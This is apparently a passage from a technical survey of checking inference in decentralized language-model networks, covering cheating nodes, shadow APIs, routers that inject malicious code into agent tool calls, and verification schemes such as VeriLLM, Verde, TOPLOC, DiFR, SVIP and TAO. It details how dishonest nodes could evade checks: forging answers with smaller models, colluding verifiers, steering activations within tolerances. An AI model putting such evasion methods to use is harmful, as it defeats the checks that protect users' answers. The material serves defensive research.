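A free-rider with one stage has fewer options because the next node needs activations of a certain size and kind, and the output of an unrelated small model would not fit. Skipping a few layers does less damage. In most language models each layer adds its result to its input, so the activations stay in roughly the right form. A node that holds 20 layers and skips 5 saves a quarter of its work.

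The last stage is the most useful to a manipulator. Because the output layer is public, the last node's owner can work out which activation would make almost any chosen token the most likely. The owner could dictate most of the answer by repeating this for each token. Nodes earlier in the chain have less direct control because later layers run by honest participants transform what they send.

Splitting a model therefore makes most nodes less powerful, but it also gives the client more of them to worry about.

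### Cheating observed so far

The clearest evidence of cheating outside the laboratory comes from commercial services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models, and used their responses to identify which model was answering. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its responses matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini and appeared to be running a version of Qwen2.5.

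One service advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash but seemed to supply the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a price ratio of more than seven to one. Its clients may have lost money without getting worse answers. All of these identifications rest on patterns in the responses, because nobody outside the companies could inspect their machines.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers, services that pass requests to models and return the responses. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, the instructions an AI agent issues to run a command or install software. The altered instructions were still in a valid format, so the user's computer would have run them. These nine were about 2% of the routers tested, but the true share may be higher because a router that attacked only selected users could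 have passed the test.

A router handles plain text on its way between the client and the model, much as a whole-model node does. The study is therefore good evidence that some operators in that position will alter answers, and an altered tool call can do more harm than a misleading paragraph. The study is weaker evidence about nodes that hold one stage, because they would have to produce the same malicious command through activations. The activation attacks by Shi and colleagues and in *Steering in the Shadows* were laboratory experiments.

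Lin and Zhang treat the deceptive sellers as a warning of what paid nodes would do. Paid nodes have the same motive, and an anonymous owner of one graphics card has less reputation to lose than a company. But none of these services was a node in a swarm, so the surveys don't measure how often swarm nodes cheat.

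## Catching false results by repeating the work

A client who doubts an answer can ask other nodes to compute it again. Volunteer computing projects needed such checks long before anyone ran language models on peer-to-peer networks, because anyone could join and return bad results. *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems* (Sarmenta, 2002) describes two basic methods. In voting, several nodes do the same job and the client accepts the result that most of them return. In spot-checking, the client repeats only a random sample of jobs and drops any node that returned a wrong result.

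### Voting and spot checks

Suppose that 10% of nodes are malicious and have agreed on the same false result. If the client sends a job to three nodes picked at random, the lie wins whenever at least two of them are malicious. The chance of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. A single node would have returned the lie 10% of the time, so the client has paid three times as much to avoid roughly three quarters of the false results. Asking two nodes first, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same error rate with an average of 2.18 copies of each job.

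Extra copies help much less when many nodes are malicious:

| Malicious nodes | Lie wins with 3 copies | Lie wins with 5 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* simulated 200 volunteers working through batches of 10,000 jobs. If 20% of them were saboteurs, voting would have needed more than 32 times the original work to reduce the error rate to one in a million.

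If strangers hold different stages of the model, voting at every stage stops more false results than voting only on the final answer. Suppose there are four stages and 5% of nodes are malicious. If the client runs three separate chains and compares their answers, each chain has a 19% chance of including a malicious node, and a coordinated lie wins 9% of the time. If three nodes compute each stage and vote before passing the result on, a lie gets through at one or more stages only 2.9% of the time. Both methods use 12 nodes, but voting at every stage requires comparing activations within a tolerance, since honest nodes round differently.

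Spot checks are much cheaper. If the client rechecks 5% of jobs, a node that falsifies 50 of them gets caught with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92,

or 92%, for about 5% more work. In Sarmenta's scheme, the client then throws away everything that node has returned and has other nodes redo it. This suits a scientific project that uses its results only when a batch is complete. It is less useful for a chatbot, because the client may have acted on the false answers already.

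A patient saboteur falsifies results less often. If 5% of 1,000 jobs are checked, falsifying about 20 does the most damage. The saboteur then has a 37% chance of never being caught, and about seven false results survive on average.

Sarmenta also combined the two methods. The system estimates the probability that each result is correct, based on how many nodes agree on it and how many spot checks those nodes have passed. It sends the job to more nodes until the probability is high enough. In the simulation with 20% saboteurs, this reduced the error rate to one in a million with about three times the original work. The estimate depends on an assumed maximum share of saboteurs, which is hard to know in an open swarm.

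### How Sybil identities and collusion defeat the checks

The 10% in these calculations is a share of identities, not of people or computers. Suppose a swarm has 900 honest nodes and 100 malicious ones, and the attacker registers another 800 under new names. Half of the identities are now malicious, and the false result wins half of the votes. The attacker does not need 800 more graphics cards, because returning an agreed false result takes almost no computation.

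Voting is also much weaker against nodes that coordinate, because they can return the same false result. Without coordination, false results from malicious nodes would rarely match, so the client would usually see three different results and know something was wrong.

Sybil identities do not change the 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 lies, but they make catching one much less useful, because an attacker can tell each lie under a different name. On average, the checks then expose two or three names, and the other 47 or 48 lies go undetected.

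Collusion makes false results harder to catch when other nodes do the checking. If a tenth of them collude with the attacker, the chance of catching a node that returns 50 false results falls only from 92% to 90%. If half of them do, it falls to 72%. A malicious checker can also falsely accuse an honest node, which leaves the client with two conflicting results and no way to tell which is right. Someone has to settle the dispute, either by recomputing the job on a trusted machine or by holding a vote.

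### Deposits and penalties

A network can make new identities expensive by requiring a deposit from each one. Suppose that a verifier checks a fraction *q* of jobs, that a successful lie saves the node *g*, and that a node caught lying loses *S*. The node expects to gain (1 − *q*)*g* from the lie and to lose *qS*, so lying does not pay when

*qS* > (1 − *q*)*g*.

If *q* is 5%, *S* must exceed 19*g*. A node that saves one cent per lie needs more than 19 cents at stake.

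Lin and Zhang make two less favourable assumptions. They assume that a cheating node keeps the saving even when caught, which raises the minimum to 20*g*, and that a check detects only 90% of false results, which raises it to about 22*g*. Their market holds each payment for seven days and uses a node's unpaid earnings as most of the deposit, so an owner needs almost no money to join. It chooses which jobs to check using a random number published only after the node has delivered its result.

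A busy node always has a lot of unpaid earnings to lose, so the market can check it rarely. Lin and Zhang calculate that about one check every three days is enough, including a safety factor of two, whether the node does 200 jobs a day or 20,000. A new node has little to lose, so the market always checks its first job, then gradually lowers the rate to about 2% by the hundredth job.

These sums work only if a node's owner is just trying to earn money from the jobs. If a node does 2,000 jobs a day, each producing 1,000 tokens, one check every three days covers about one job in 6,300. The owner could falsify 1,000 answers with an 87% chance of never being caught. At BeeNet's prices, an owner who was caught would lose about 78 US cents in unpaid earnings. A saboteur, or a company that wants chatbots to recommend its product, would readily accept that loss. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that an outside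 source of profit, such as selling users' prompts, would invalidate their calculation. They also assume that the people who check the jobs do not collude with the nodes' owners.

### VeriLLM: checking a finished answer in one pass

Checking an answer can be much faster than generating it. To generate an answer, the graphics card has to read all the weights from memory again for every token. A verifier with the finished answer can process all the tokens together, as if they were part of the prompt, and read the weights only once. *VeriLLM* uses this difference and puts the cost of a check at about 1% of the cost of generating the answer. The protocol has six steps:

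1. A scheduler assigns one node at each stage to generate the answer and several others to verify it. It uses a random draw that anyone can check.
2. As the nodes generate the answer, each one signs a commitment to its activations. A commitment is a short code that fixes a list of numbers without revealing them. The node can later reveal any one number and prove that it was on the list. The scheduler stores the activations themselves.
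3. When the answer is complete, the scheduler sends each verifier the activations that entered its stage. The verifier runs its layers on all of them in one pass. Verifiers at different stages can work at the same time, because the inputs to every stage are already on record.
4. Each verifier commits to its own activations for the last token. Only then does it receive the original node's activations, compare the two sets within a tolerance and commit to a verdict.
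5. A second random draw picks some positions in the list. The verifiers reveal their numbers at those positions, and a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, compares them with the original node's numbers.
6. The majority verdict decides whether the answer passes. Verifiers who voted with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose part of their deposits, as does a node whose answer fails. A rejected node can appeal once to a larger group of verifiers.

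The protocol requires verifiers to commit to their activations because they, too, may skip the computation. If most answers are honest, a verifier can approve everything without checking and nearly always be right. But a verifier that skips the computation has no activations to commit to. The protocol needs only the last token's activations, because attention makes them depend on all the earlier tokens.

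The scheduler sends checks in the same format as ordinary jobs so that nodes can't tell them apart. This works only while a node is reading a prompt, because if tokens arrive one at a time, the node can tell that it is generating a real answer.

Neither measure prevents collusion. A node that falsified its activations can send them to colluding verifiers, who can then reveal matching numbers. *VeriLLM* therefore assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest. Appeals protect an honest node from an unlucky draw of malicious verifiers, but a node whose false result they approved has no reason to appeal, so an honest verifier who was outvoted would have to raise the dispute.

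### Whether a check really costs 1%

*VeriLLM* supports the 1% figure with a formula that divides the number of prompt tokens by the total number of tokens. For the 512-token prompt and 128-token answer in its own test, the formula gives 80%. The measured times are better evidence. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 1,278 milliseconds to generate the answer, and the verifier's pass took 33 milliseconds, or 2.6% of that time. The blockchain steps added 15 milliseconds. If three verifiers each spent 33 milliseconds, their combined time was about 8% of the generation time.

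Even the 2.6% figure depends on how busy the original node is. A verifier does about as much arithmetic as the node that generated the answer, and saves time only by reading the weights less often. A busy node also saves on reading, because it generates answers for many clients each time it reads the weights. If a card could generate 32 answers in the time it takes to generate one, each answer would take about 40 milliseconds of its time, not much more than the check.

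Long prompts also reduce the advantage, because the verifier has to process the whole prompt again. At the speeds in the test, summarising a 10,000-token document in 100 tokens would take about 1.5 seconds, and checking the summary would take about half a second, a third as long.

The same shortcut that lets a verifier check an answer with little computation also lets a node forge one. The node can write the answer with a small model, then run the large model over the finished text once to get genuine activations. To catch this, the verifier confirms that the large model would have picked each token. This is simple if the model always takes the most probable token. If it picks at random among likely ones, the verifier has to repeat the same random choices. The protocol caught more than 99.8% of forged answers in tests.

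With the chosen tolerance settings, the comparison caught 99.85% of attacks but also flagged 1.9% of honest results, above Lin and Zhang's limit of about 0.9% for a workable market. A majority vote of three verifiers would reduce false flags to about 0.1% if their errors were independent. They may well not be, because an honest node with unusual hardware could differ from all three verifiers in the same way.

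Each check also exposes the prompt to more strangers. Suppose 5% of nodes try to read the prompts they receive. If three verifiers repeat the work of the one node at the first stage, the chance that at least one of the four is such a node rises from 5% to 19%.

### Verde: finding the one disputed operation

In *VeriLLM*, a majority decides who is right. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get the correct result if even one node is honest. Two or more nodes do the same job. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds the first operation on which they differ and runs only that one. The client can be the referee.

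The idea comes from work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary programs. Suppose two nodes start from the same data, run the same 1,024 steps and end with different results. The referee asks both for a hash of their data after step 512. If the hashes match, the nodes first disagreed after that step. Otherwise, they first disagreed at or before it. Each question halves the range, so ten questions are enough to find the step where they first disagreed. The nodes agree on that step's input but not its output, so at least one of them computed it wrong.

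Verde speeds this up by asking for many hashes at once. In a training run of 8,000 steps, it works like this:

1. Each node saves its weights at 20 points during training and sends the referee a hash for each. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The nodes rerun those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. One more round finds the single step.
3. Within that step, each node sends a hash for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in a fixed order. The referee finds the first one that differs.
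4. The nodes reveal what they recorded for this operation. If one used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can tell from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs the operation itself.

The nodes repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute. The main burden is storage, which comes to a few hundred gigabytes for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. With 100 saved points per round, the nodes would repeat only about 1% but have to store a few terabytes. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources the model does. The same method works for inference.

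Verde gives better protection than voting and needs fewer copies of the work. If 10% of nodes are malicious and a client picks two at random, both are malicious 1% of the time, whereas a majority of three is malicious 2.8% of the time. If half of the nodes are malicious, those rates rise to 25% and 50%. Verde also shows which node cheated and at which operation, so a network can take that node's deposit without relying on anyone's opinion. But if all the chosen nodes are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their results.

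### What reproducible arithmetic costs

The referee compares hashes, so honest nodes must produce the same numbers down to the last bit. A single rounding difference between two honest nodes would start a dispute. The referee would then run the operation itself, get a result that matches at most one of theirs, and blame an honest node.

Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that prevents this by fixing the order of additions. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the card compute different output numbers at the same time, but makes it add up the products for each one in a set order. The card has less freedom to divide up the work, so it runs more slowly. These are the increases in running time that they measured:

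| Model | Graphics card | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (small adapters only) |

The A100 is a data-centre card, and the T4 is closer to what a volunteer might have. For the larger model, inference takes about twice as long as usual and two nodes have to run it, so the total computing time is about four times that of a single unchecked run.

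The real overhead is probably higher, because these figures compare RepOps with ordinary software running at the same four-byte precision, while most people run language models at two bytes per parameter or fewer. RepOps did not support those smaller formats, because cards follow a common standard for them less consistently. At four bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 280 GB instead of the 140 GB it needs at two, and so about twice as many nodes. Arun and colleagues tested only models that fit on one card and left models split across several cards to future work.

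In a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, nodes compute at higher precision, round the results and record which way they rounded any value close to the boundary between rounding up and down. Training GPT-2 this way took 20% to 40% longer, and each step produced 18 MB of rounding records. The method fails if results differ between machines by more than the extra precision can absorb.

A client can limit this extra work by sending only a random sample of jobs to a second node, but it will then miss false results in the jobs it doesn't check.

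### Comparing answers with those of other nodes

Some networks avoid rounding problems by judging the text of the answers. The Gaia network groups nodes that are supposed to run the same model with the same knowledge base, a collection of documents the model can consult. A popular group can have more than 1,000 nodes. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which approved validators put random questions to every node in a group. Software turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and flags nodes whose answers lie far from the rest. A flagged node may lose rewards or part of its deposit, or be suspended.

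Yuan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. They asked each model 20 factual questions, 25 times each. They report that the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the variation within one model, but their figures for distance and variation give about 25 to 51 times.

Even the corrected ratio is misleading, because it compares a distance between models summed over all 1,536 numbers with a variation averaged per number. Measured the same way as the distance, a typical Llama answer is about 0.24 from the average Llama answer. The average answers of the two Gemma models are only 0.16 apart, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Averaging 25 answers to the same question reduces the random variation to about 0.05, so the method could still work if the validators ask each question many times.

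The test may also detect differences in style more than in content. The largest difference was between Llama and the bigger Gemma on who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, a question both presumably answered correctly. Yuan and colleagues did not test a node running a compressed copy of the right model, a more likely fraud that would be harder to spot. A node could also pass by recognising the validators' questions and cheating only on the others. If most nodes in a group ran the same wrong model, the honest ones would be the outliers.

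### Paying for quality

Proof of Quality rewards nodes for good answers without checking which model wrote them. Other nodes, called evaluators, use small models to score each answer, and the network combines their scores to set the payment. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when evaluators are unreliable or dishonest. Five language models answered 200 questions and summarised 200 news articles, and five evaluators scored the results.

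One evaluator gave misleading scores even though it wasn't malicious. Tian and colleagues compared the scores with a simple measure of quality, the word overlap between each answer and a reference answer. The correlation was between 0.73 and 0.75 for the three best evaluators, but −0.49 for the misleading one, which tended to give better answers lower scores. Taking the median of all five scores largely solved this problem, with a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the average.

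Tian and colleagues then simulated attacks in which 80% of evaluators were dishonest. The table shows the change in average payment to the nodes that wrote the answers.

| Attack | Using the average score | Using the median score |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Make occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% |
| Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% |

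The median helped against erratic scores but made coordinated attacks slightly more damaging. Only one of the five evaluators was honest, and the network picked three for each answer, so at least two of the three were always dishonest. When the dishonest evaluators all shifted their scores in the same direction, the median tended to move with them, while an honest score could still pull the average back a little. In a large network with 10% dishonest evaluators, dishonest scores would form a majority of three only 2.8% of the time, as in ordinary voting.

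Tian and colleagues also tried giving less weight to evaluators who often disagreed with the rest, but this worked no better than a plain average. An evaluator lost trust only when its score was more than 5 points from the combined score on a 10-point scale, so most evaluators' weights rose to the maximum. The simulation kept the share of dishonest evaluators fixed and did not let an attacker add Sybil identities.

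The evaluators scored each answer by comparing it with a correct one. Clients could not do this in practice, because a client who already had the correct answer would not need to ask the network. A high score also does not show that the node ran the promised model, and a fluent answer with one altered number could still score well.

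## Checking results with compact fingerprints of activations

A verifier that reruns a node's work needs a record of what the node computed. The full activations take up too much space to keep. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the last layer's activations for 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens would fill 6.7 terabytes. A cryptographic hash is tiny, but one rounding difference changes it completely. A fingerprint is a short summary that changes only slightly when the activations change slightly. Most fingerprint checks work like this:

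1. While generating the answer, the node computes a fingerprint of its activations and sends it along with the text. After that, the node cannot change it.
2. The verifier runs the promised model over the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass, as in *VeriLLM*.
3. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and accepts the answer if the two differ by less than a set tolerance.

### TOPLOC: keeping the largest numbers

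*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint made from the activations that leave the model's last layer. For every 32 tokens the node generates, the fingerprint includes the 128 activations with the largest absolute values and their positions.

Rounding differences affect large activations less than small ones. A small activation is often what remains after two large numbers almost cancel out, so a slight rounding difference can change it completely. Computers store a number as a mantissa multiplied by a power of two. For example, 12 is 1.5 × 2³, with a mantissa of 1.5 and an exponent of 3. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the exponents of the 128 largest activations matched between generating an answer and checking it 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 activations.

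A list of 128 positions and values would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC shortens it by sending the formula for a curve through all the points. Suppose there are only two points, the value 10 at position 3 and the value 14 at position 5. Both lie on the line *y* = 2*x* + 4, so the node sends only the 2 and the 4. The verifier finds the largest values in its own activations. If they are also at positions 3 and 5, the formula gives 10 and 14, and the verifier compares these with its own values. If one is at position 8 instead, the formula gives 20 there, which probably won't match the verifier's value.

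A curve through 128 points needs 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a set value, and two more bytes record that value. The total is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. The full activations for the same answer would take about 8 MB.

With the usual two-byte number format, an answer fails if any of these is true:

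- more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ;
- where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average;
- the median difference is more than 8 steps.

The mantissa has 128 steps in this format, so an average difference of 10 steps means the values are off by roughly 4% to 8%. This tolerance is generous, but honest machines came fairly close to it, with a worst average of 6.3 steps.

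### What TOPLOC detects

Ong and colleagues tested different graphics cards, different attention software and models split across two cards. They also tested substituted models and hidden instructions added to the prompt. The table shows how many exponents differed.

| What the node did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different hardware or software | At most 28 |
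| Added an instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added an instruction to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Added an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, with no honest run flagged and no altered run accepted. They chose the limits after looking at some of the same measurements, so the perfect score on honest runs was partly guaranteed. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works.

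The check also caught nodes that used two bytes per number after promising four. All the exponents could match, but the mantissas differed by an average of at least 27,892 steps, and the limit for the four-byte format is 256. A node is more likely to cheat by going from two bytes to one. In early experiments, the difference between those two formats was small, and Ong and colleagues thought it might be a reliable signal only if the node and verifier used the same hardware and attention software. They did not test compression of the stored keys and values, and they expect slight changes to a model's training to be much harder to detect.

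Adding the fingerprint took about 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The check took 81 milliseconds, the same as with the full activations, so the fingerprint reduces storage but not computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that the verifier still needs the weights, a lot of graphics memory and a full pass through the model.

TOPLOC cannot establish which model generated the text, so on its own it does not stop the forgery that *VeriLLM* guards against, in which a smaller model generates the answer and the promised model only processes it.

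### Two public runs

TOPLOC's developers work at Prime Intellect, a company that organises training on other people's computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used TOPLOC when training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Anyone could contribute a node to generate completions. The organisers' nodes checked a random sample of the completions and computed the model updates. Producing fingerprints slowed the contributed nodes by about 1%, and checking a completion was up to 100 times faster than generating it.

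The validators also ran two checks on the text itself. To stop nodes from saving work by ending early, they rejected any completion that stopped before the maximum length unless the promised model gave the end marker a probability above 10%. They also checked the probability that the promised model gave to each chosen token, because unusually many of these should be close to zero if a smaller model wrote the text.

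The validators were trusted, which avoids the problem of colluding verifiers. It also means that the participants had to rely on the company's judgment.

Prime Intellect's next project, SYNTHETIC-2, split large models such as DeepSeek-R1 across several nodes. *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes a second version of TOPLOC for this arrangement. The validator first checks only the final result. If it passes, every node gets its reward. If it fails, the validator replays the stages one by one, and the first node whose result does not match loses its reward. This keeps routine checks simple, but it assumes that any misconduct worth punishing will be detectable in the final result.

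According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 graphics cards produced four million samples. A typical check used about 1/25 as much computation as the original work. The company reports a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, based on 37 penalties.

That rate is 37 divided by four million, so it counts every penalty as a mistake, which is correct only if the run caught no real cheats. If the validators checked only some of the samples, the error rate per check was higher. The result is encouraging about honest nodes, but it is little evidence of how well the system catches dishonest ones. At least 736 of the cards were data-centre models in groups of eight, so the hardware was probably less varied than in a swarm of home computers.

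### Checking which tokens the node chose

The second version of TOPLOC also checks the choice of tokens by making the random part of the choice repeatable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method in detail and tests it.

Many inference programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the node and the verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token.

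Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", and the random numbers added to them are 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the node should choose "no". The verifier's totals differ slightly because of rounding, at 2.31 and 2.59, but it also chooses "no". If the node had returned "yes", its token's total would have been 0.28 below that of the verifier's choice. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens. Honest nodes have small gaps because they disagree with the verifier only when two totals are almost equal.

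The method needs no extra data from the node. In tests on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of an honest node's tokens matched the verifier's. But more than 95% of a slightly altered model's tokens also matched, so the verifier needs many tokens to tell the two apart. It needed about 300 to detect four-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect eight-bit compression of the stored keys and values.

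Without a shared seed, a verifier can still measure how probable the tokens are under the promised model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting how randomly the altered model chose its tokens, but the same adjustment did not defeat the test that uses a shared seed.

A client can avoid needing a seed by asking the node to always choose the most probable token. But a dishonest node could recognise these requests and use the right model only for them.

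The second method in *DiFR* compares activations. The node multiplies each activation by a table of random numbers that it shares with the verifier. This reduces each activation from thousands of numbers to a few. Two activations that were far apart usually stay far apart afterward. The method detected four-bit compression from about two to four tokens.

It also needed less data than TOPLOC to detect eight-bit compression of keys and values. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on matching hardware, it needed 0.3 bytes per token for near-perfect detection, while TOPLOC needed 0.6. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 ran on one type of card and the verifier used another, it needed 7.25 bytes and TOPLOC needed 32.

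Like TOPLOC, this fingerprint cannot establish which model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that faking it would save nothing, because a cheater would have to run the promised model anyway. This argument is convincing for an owner whose card cannot hold the model, but less so for others, because a single pass over finished text often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation does. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

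Karvonen and colleagues found that two common inference programs running the same Qwen3 model with the same settings produced results that differed about as much as if one program had compressed its keys and values. They left one of the programs out of their main comparison. A network that accepted both programs as honest would also have to accept some undeclared compression.

### A test that does not need the whole model

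The methods so far are of little use to a client who cannot run the model. *SVIP* avoids this with small neural networks that a trusted platform trains in advance. Sun and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The platform gives the client a secret and gives the node a disguised version of it.
2. The node runs the promised model on the prompt. It feeds the last layer's activations and the disguised secret into a small network, which produces a summary of about 4 KB.
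3. The client uses a second small network to turn the summary into 128 numbers. A third network computes another 128 numbers from the prompt and the secret.
4. The client compares the two sets. The platform trained the networks so that they match closely only if the activations came from the promised model.

The client's part takes less than 0.01 seconds and about 1.4 GB of memory. In tests on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check missed at most 2.4% of answers from smaller substitute models and wrongly flagged 3.0% to 4.4% of honest answers. This false-alarm rate is far too high if a node loses its deposit after a single failure, since Lin and Zhang put the limit at about 0.9%. Sun and colleagues instead combine the results of many prompts. With error rates below 5%, using 30 prompts reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to less than one in 100,000, if the errors are independent.

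If the check used no secret, a node could compute a passing summary 99.9% of the time without running any language model. A node can also learn to imitate the right summaries after seeing enough examples, so Sun and colleagues recommend changing the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. They also recommend retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets, by which point an attacker who had collected them all could work out 12% to 40% of new ones, depending on the model.

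The summary comes from the activations for the prompt, so a node could pass the check and still use a smaller model to write the answer. The main tests covered different, smaller models, which are easier to detect than a compressed copy of the correct model.

### Limits for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for every operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication. The system, presented at the EuroSys conference in 2026, searches for the disputed operation much as Verde does. But it accepts small differences between nodes' results, so nodes don't need special software to make them identical.

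1. The model's owner publishes codes that identify the weights and the order of operations, along with a tolerance for each operation.
2. A node delivers its result and a commitment to it. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
3. A challenger who gets a different result can start a dispute. The node divides the model into sections and commits to the activations between them. The challenger picks the first section whose output exceeds the tolerance, and they divide that one again until a single operation remains.
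4. If the node's output for this operation is further from the correct value than rounding could explain, the node loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes using a stricter tolerance.

When a computer adds *n* numbers, the rounding error is provably at most about (*n* − 1)*u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error in one step. At four bytes per number, *u* is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 4,096 numbers, the error is therefore at most about 0.024% of that sum. Rounding errors usually partly cancel, so a limit that holds at least 99.9% of the time is 16 times smaller.

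Yao and colleagues set the stricter tolerance by running each model on four types of graphics card, recording the largest differences for 50 inputs and tripling them. The measured errors were smaller than the theoretical limits, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for language models.

The settings that TAO requires slowed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 0.3%. In a dispute, the challenger's search took 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model. The challenger also has to rerun the model beforehand to discover the error. Yao and colleagues tested TAO only at four bytes per number, a limitation it shares with Verde. TAO also requires an honest majority on the committee.

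Yao and colleagues then tried to make models choose a particular wrong token without exceeding the limits. On Qwen3, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded under the theoretical limits that allow for cancellation, and up to 12.6% under the worst-case theoretical limits. None succeeded under the measured limits.

This test probably understates the danger, because the attack targeted tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. Even the easiest group of target tokens scored about 18 points below the model's first choice on average, and the attack closed 0.77 points of that gap under the measured limits. When the second choice is at least half as probable as the first, the gap between them is less than 0.7 points, so changes within the limits could probably reverse many of these close decisions.

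The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the node sends | What the checker runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC, first version | About 8 bytes per token | The whole model, once | Another model may have written the text |
| DiFR, comparing tokens | Nothing beyond the answer | The whole model, once | Small changes take thousands of tokens to detect |
| DiFR, comparing activations | About 0.3 to 7 bytes per token in the tests above | The whole model, once | Another model may have written the text |
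| SVIP | About 4 KB per prompt | Two small networks | It tests the prompt's activations, not the answer |
| TAO | A short commitment, and activations if there is a dispute | The whole model, then part of it again in a dispute | Someone has to check within the time limit |

### Small errors that add up to any answer

*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that checking each layer within a small tolerance does not, in general, guarantee that the final answer is nearly right.

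In Zamir's model, a node reports the output of every layer. The verifier runs each layer on the output the node reported for the previous one, and accepts if no number differs from the reported value by more than δ. Zamir showed that for any network of a simple, standard type, there is another network that gives the same answers when everyone is honest, but in which errors of at most δ per number can move the final output to any value within a chosen range.

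The twin has extra channels that always carry zero in an honest run. Each layer multiplies their values by a factor *g*, and the last layer multiplies them by *M* and adds them to the output. Zeros therefore have no effect, but if the node reports a tiny nonzero number in one of these channels, that number grows at every layer.

For a network with *k* layers and outputs between −*R* and *R*, the required value is

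*M* = 2*R* / (δ*g*ᵏ⁻²).

Zamir gives an example with 20 layers, *R* = 20, δ = 0.001 and *g* = 2. An error of 0.001 after the first layer doubles 18 times, to 262. With *M* at about 0.15, this adds 40 to the output, enough to move it from one end of the range to the other. The node computes every later layer correctly, and no weight is unusually large.

The proof shows that no tolerance above zero, however small, makes layer-by-layer checks safe for every network. This matters most if the attacker also supplied the model. The twin would pass any test of its answers, and Zamir argues that audits today mostly test answers.

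A well-known public model may not have the same weakness, because a node cannot add channels to a model if the verifier knows the correct weights. The proof also applies only to simple networks without attention or normalisation, and language models have both.

Whether small errors can do serious damage in an ordinary model depends on how much its layers amplify them. Suppose that layer *r* multiplies an error in its input by at most αᵣ, and that the check allows a new error of δₗ at layer *l*. A general result in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) limits the error in the output of an *L*-layer network to

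Σₗ δₗ · αₗ₊₁ · … · α*L*.

With 20 layers and a tolerance of 0.001, the limit is 0.02 if no layer amplifies errors. It rises to 0.057 if each layer can increase them by 10%, and to more than 1,000 if each can double them. A verifier could therefore give a useful guarantee for a model whose layers amplify errors very little. Yao and colleagues considered it impractical to carry such limits through a whole deep network, so TAO checks one operation at a time.

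Experiments suggest that ordinary models are vulnerable too. Shi and colleagues found that errors no larger than the differences hardware causes between honest nodes could ruin answers. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and check, the check never identified the responsible node.

### Finding the responsible node

A verifier that compares every stage with a correct run can blame an honest node for an error from an earlier node. It can avoid this by running each stage on the input that stage received, as in *VeriLLM*, so that only a node that added its own error can fail.

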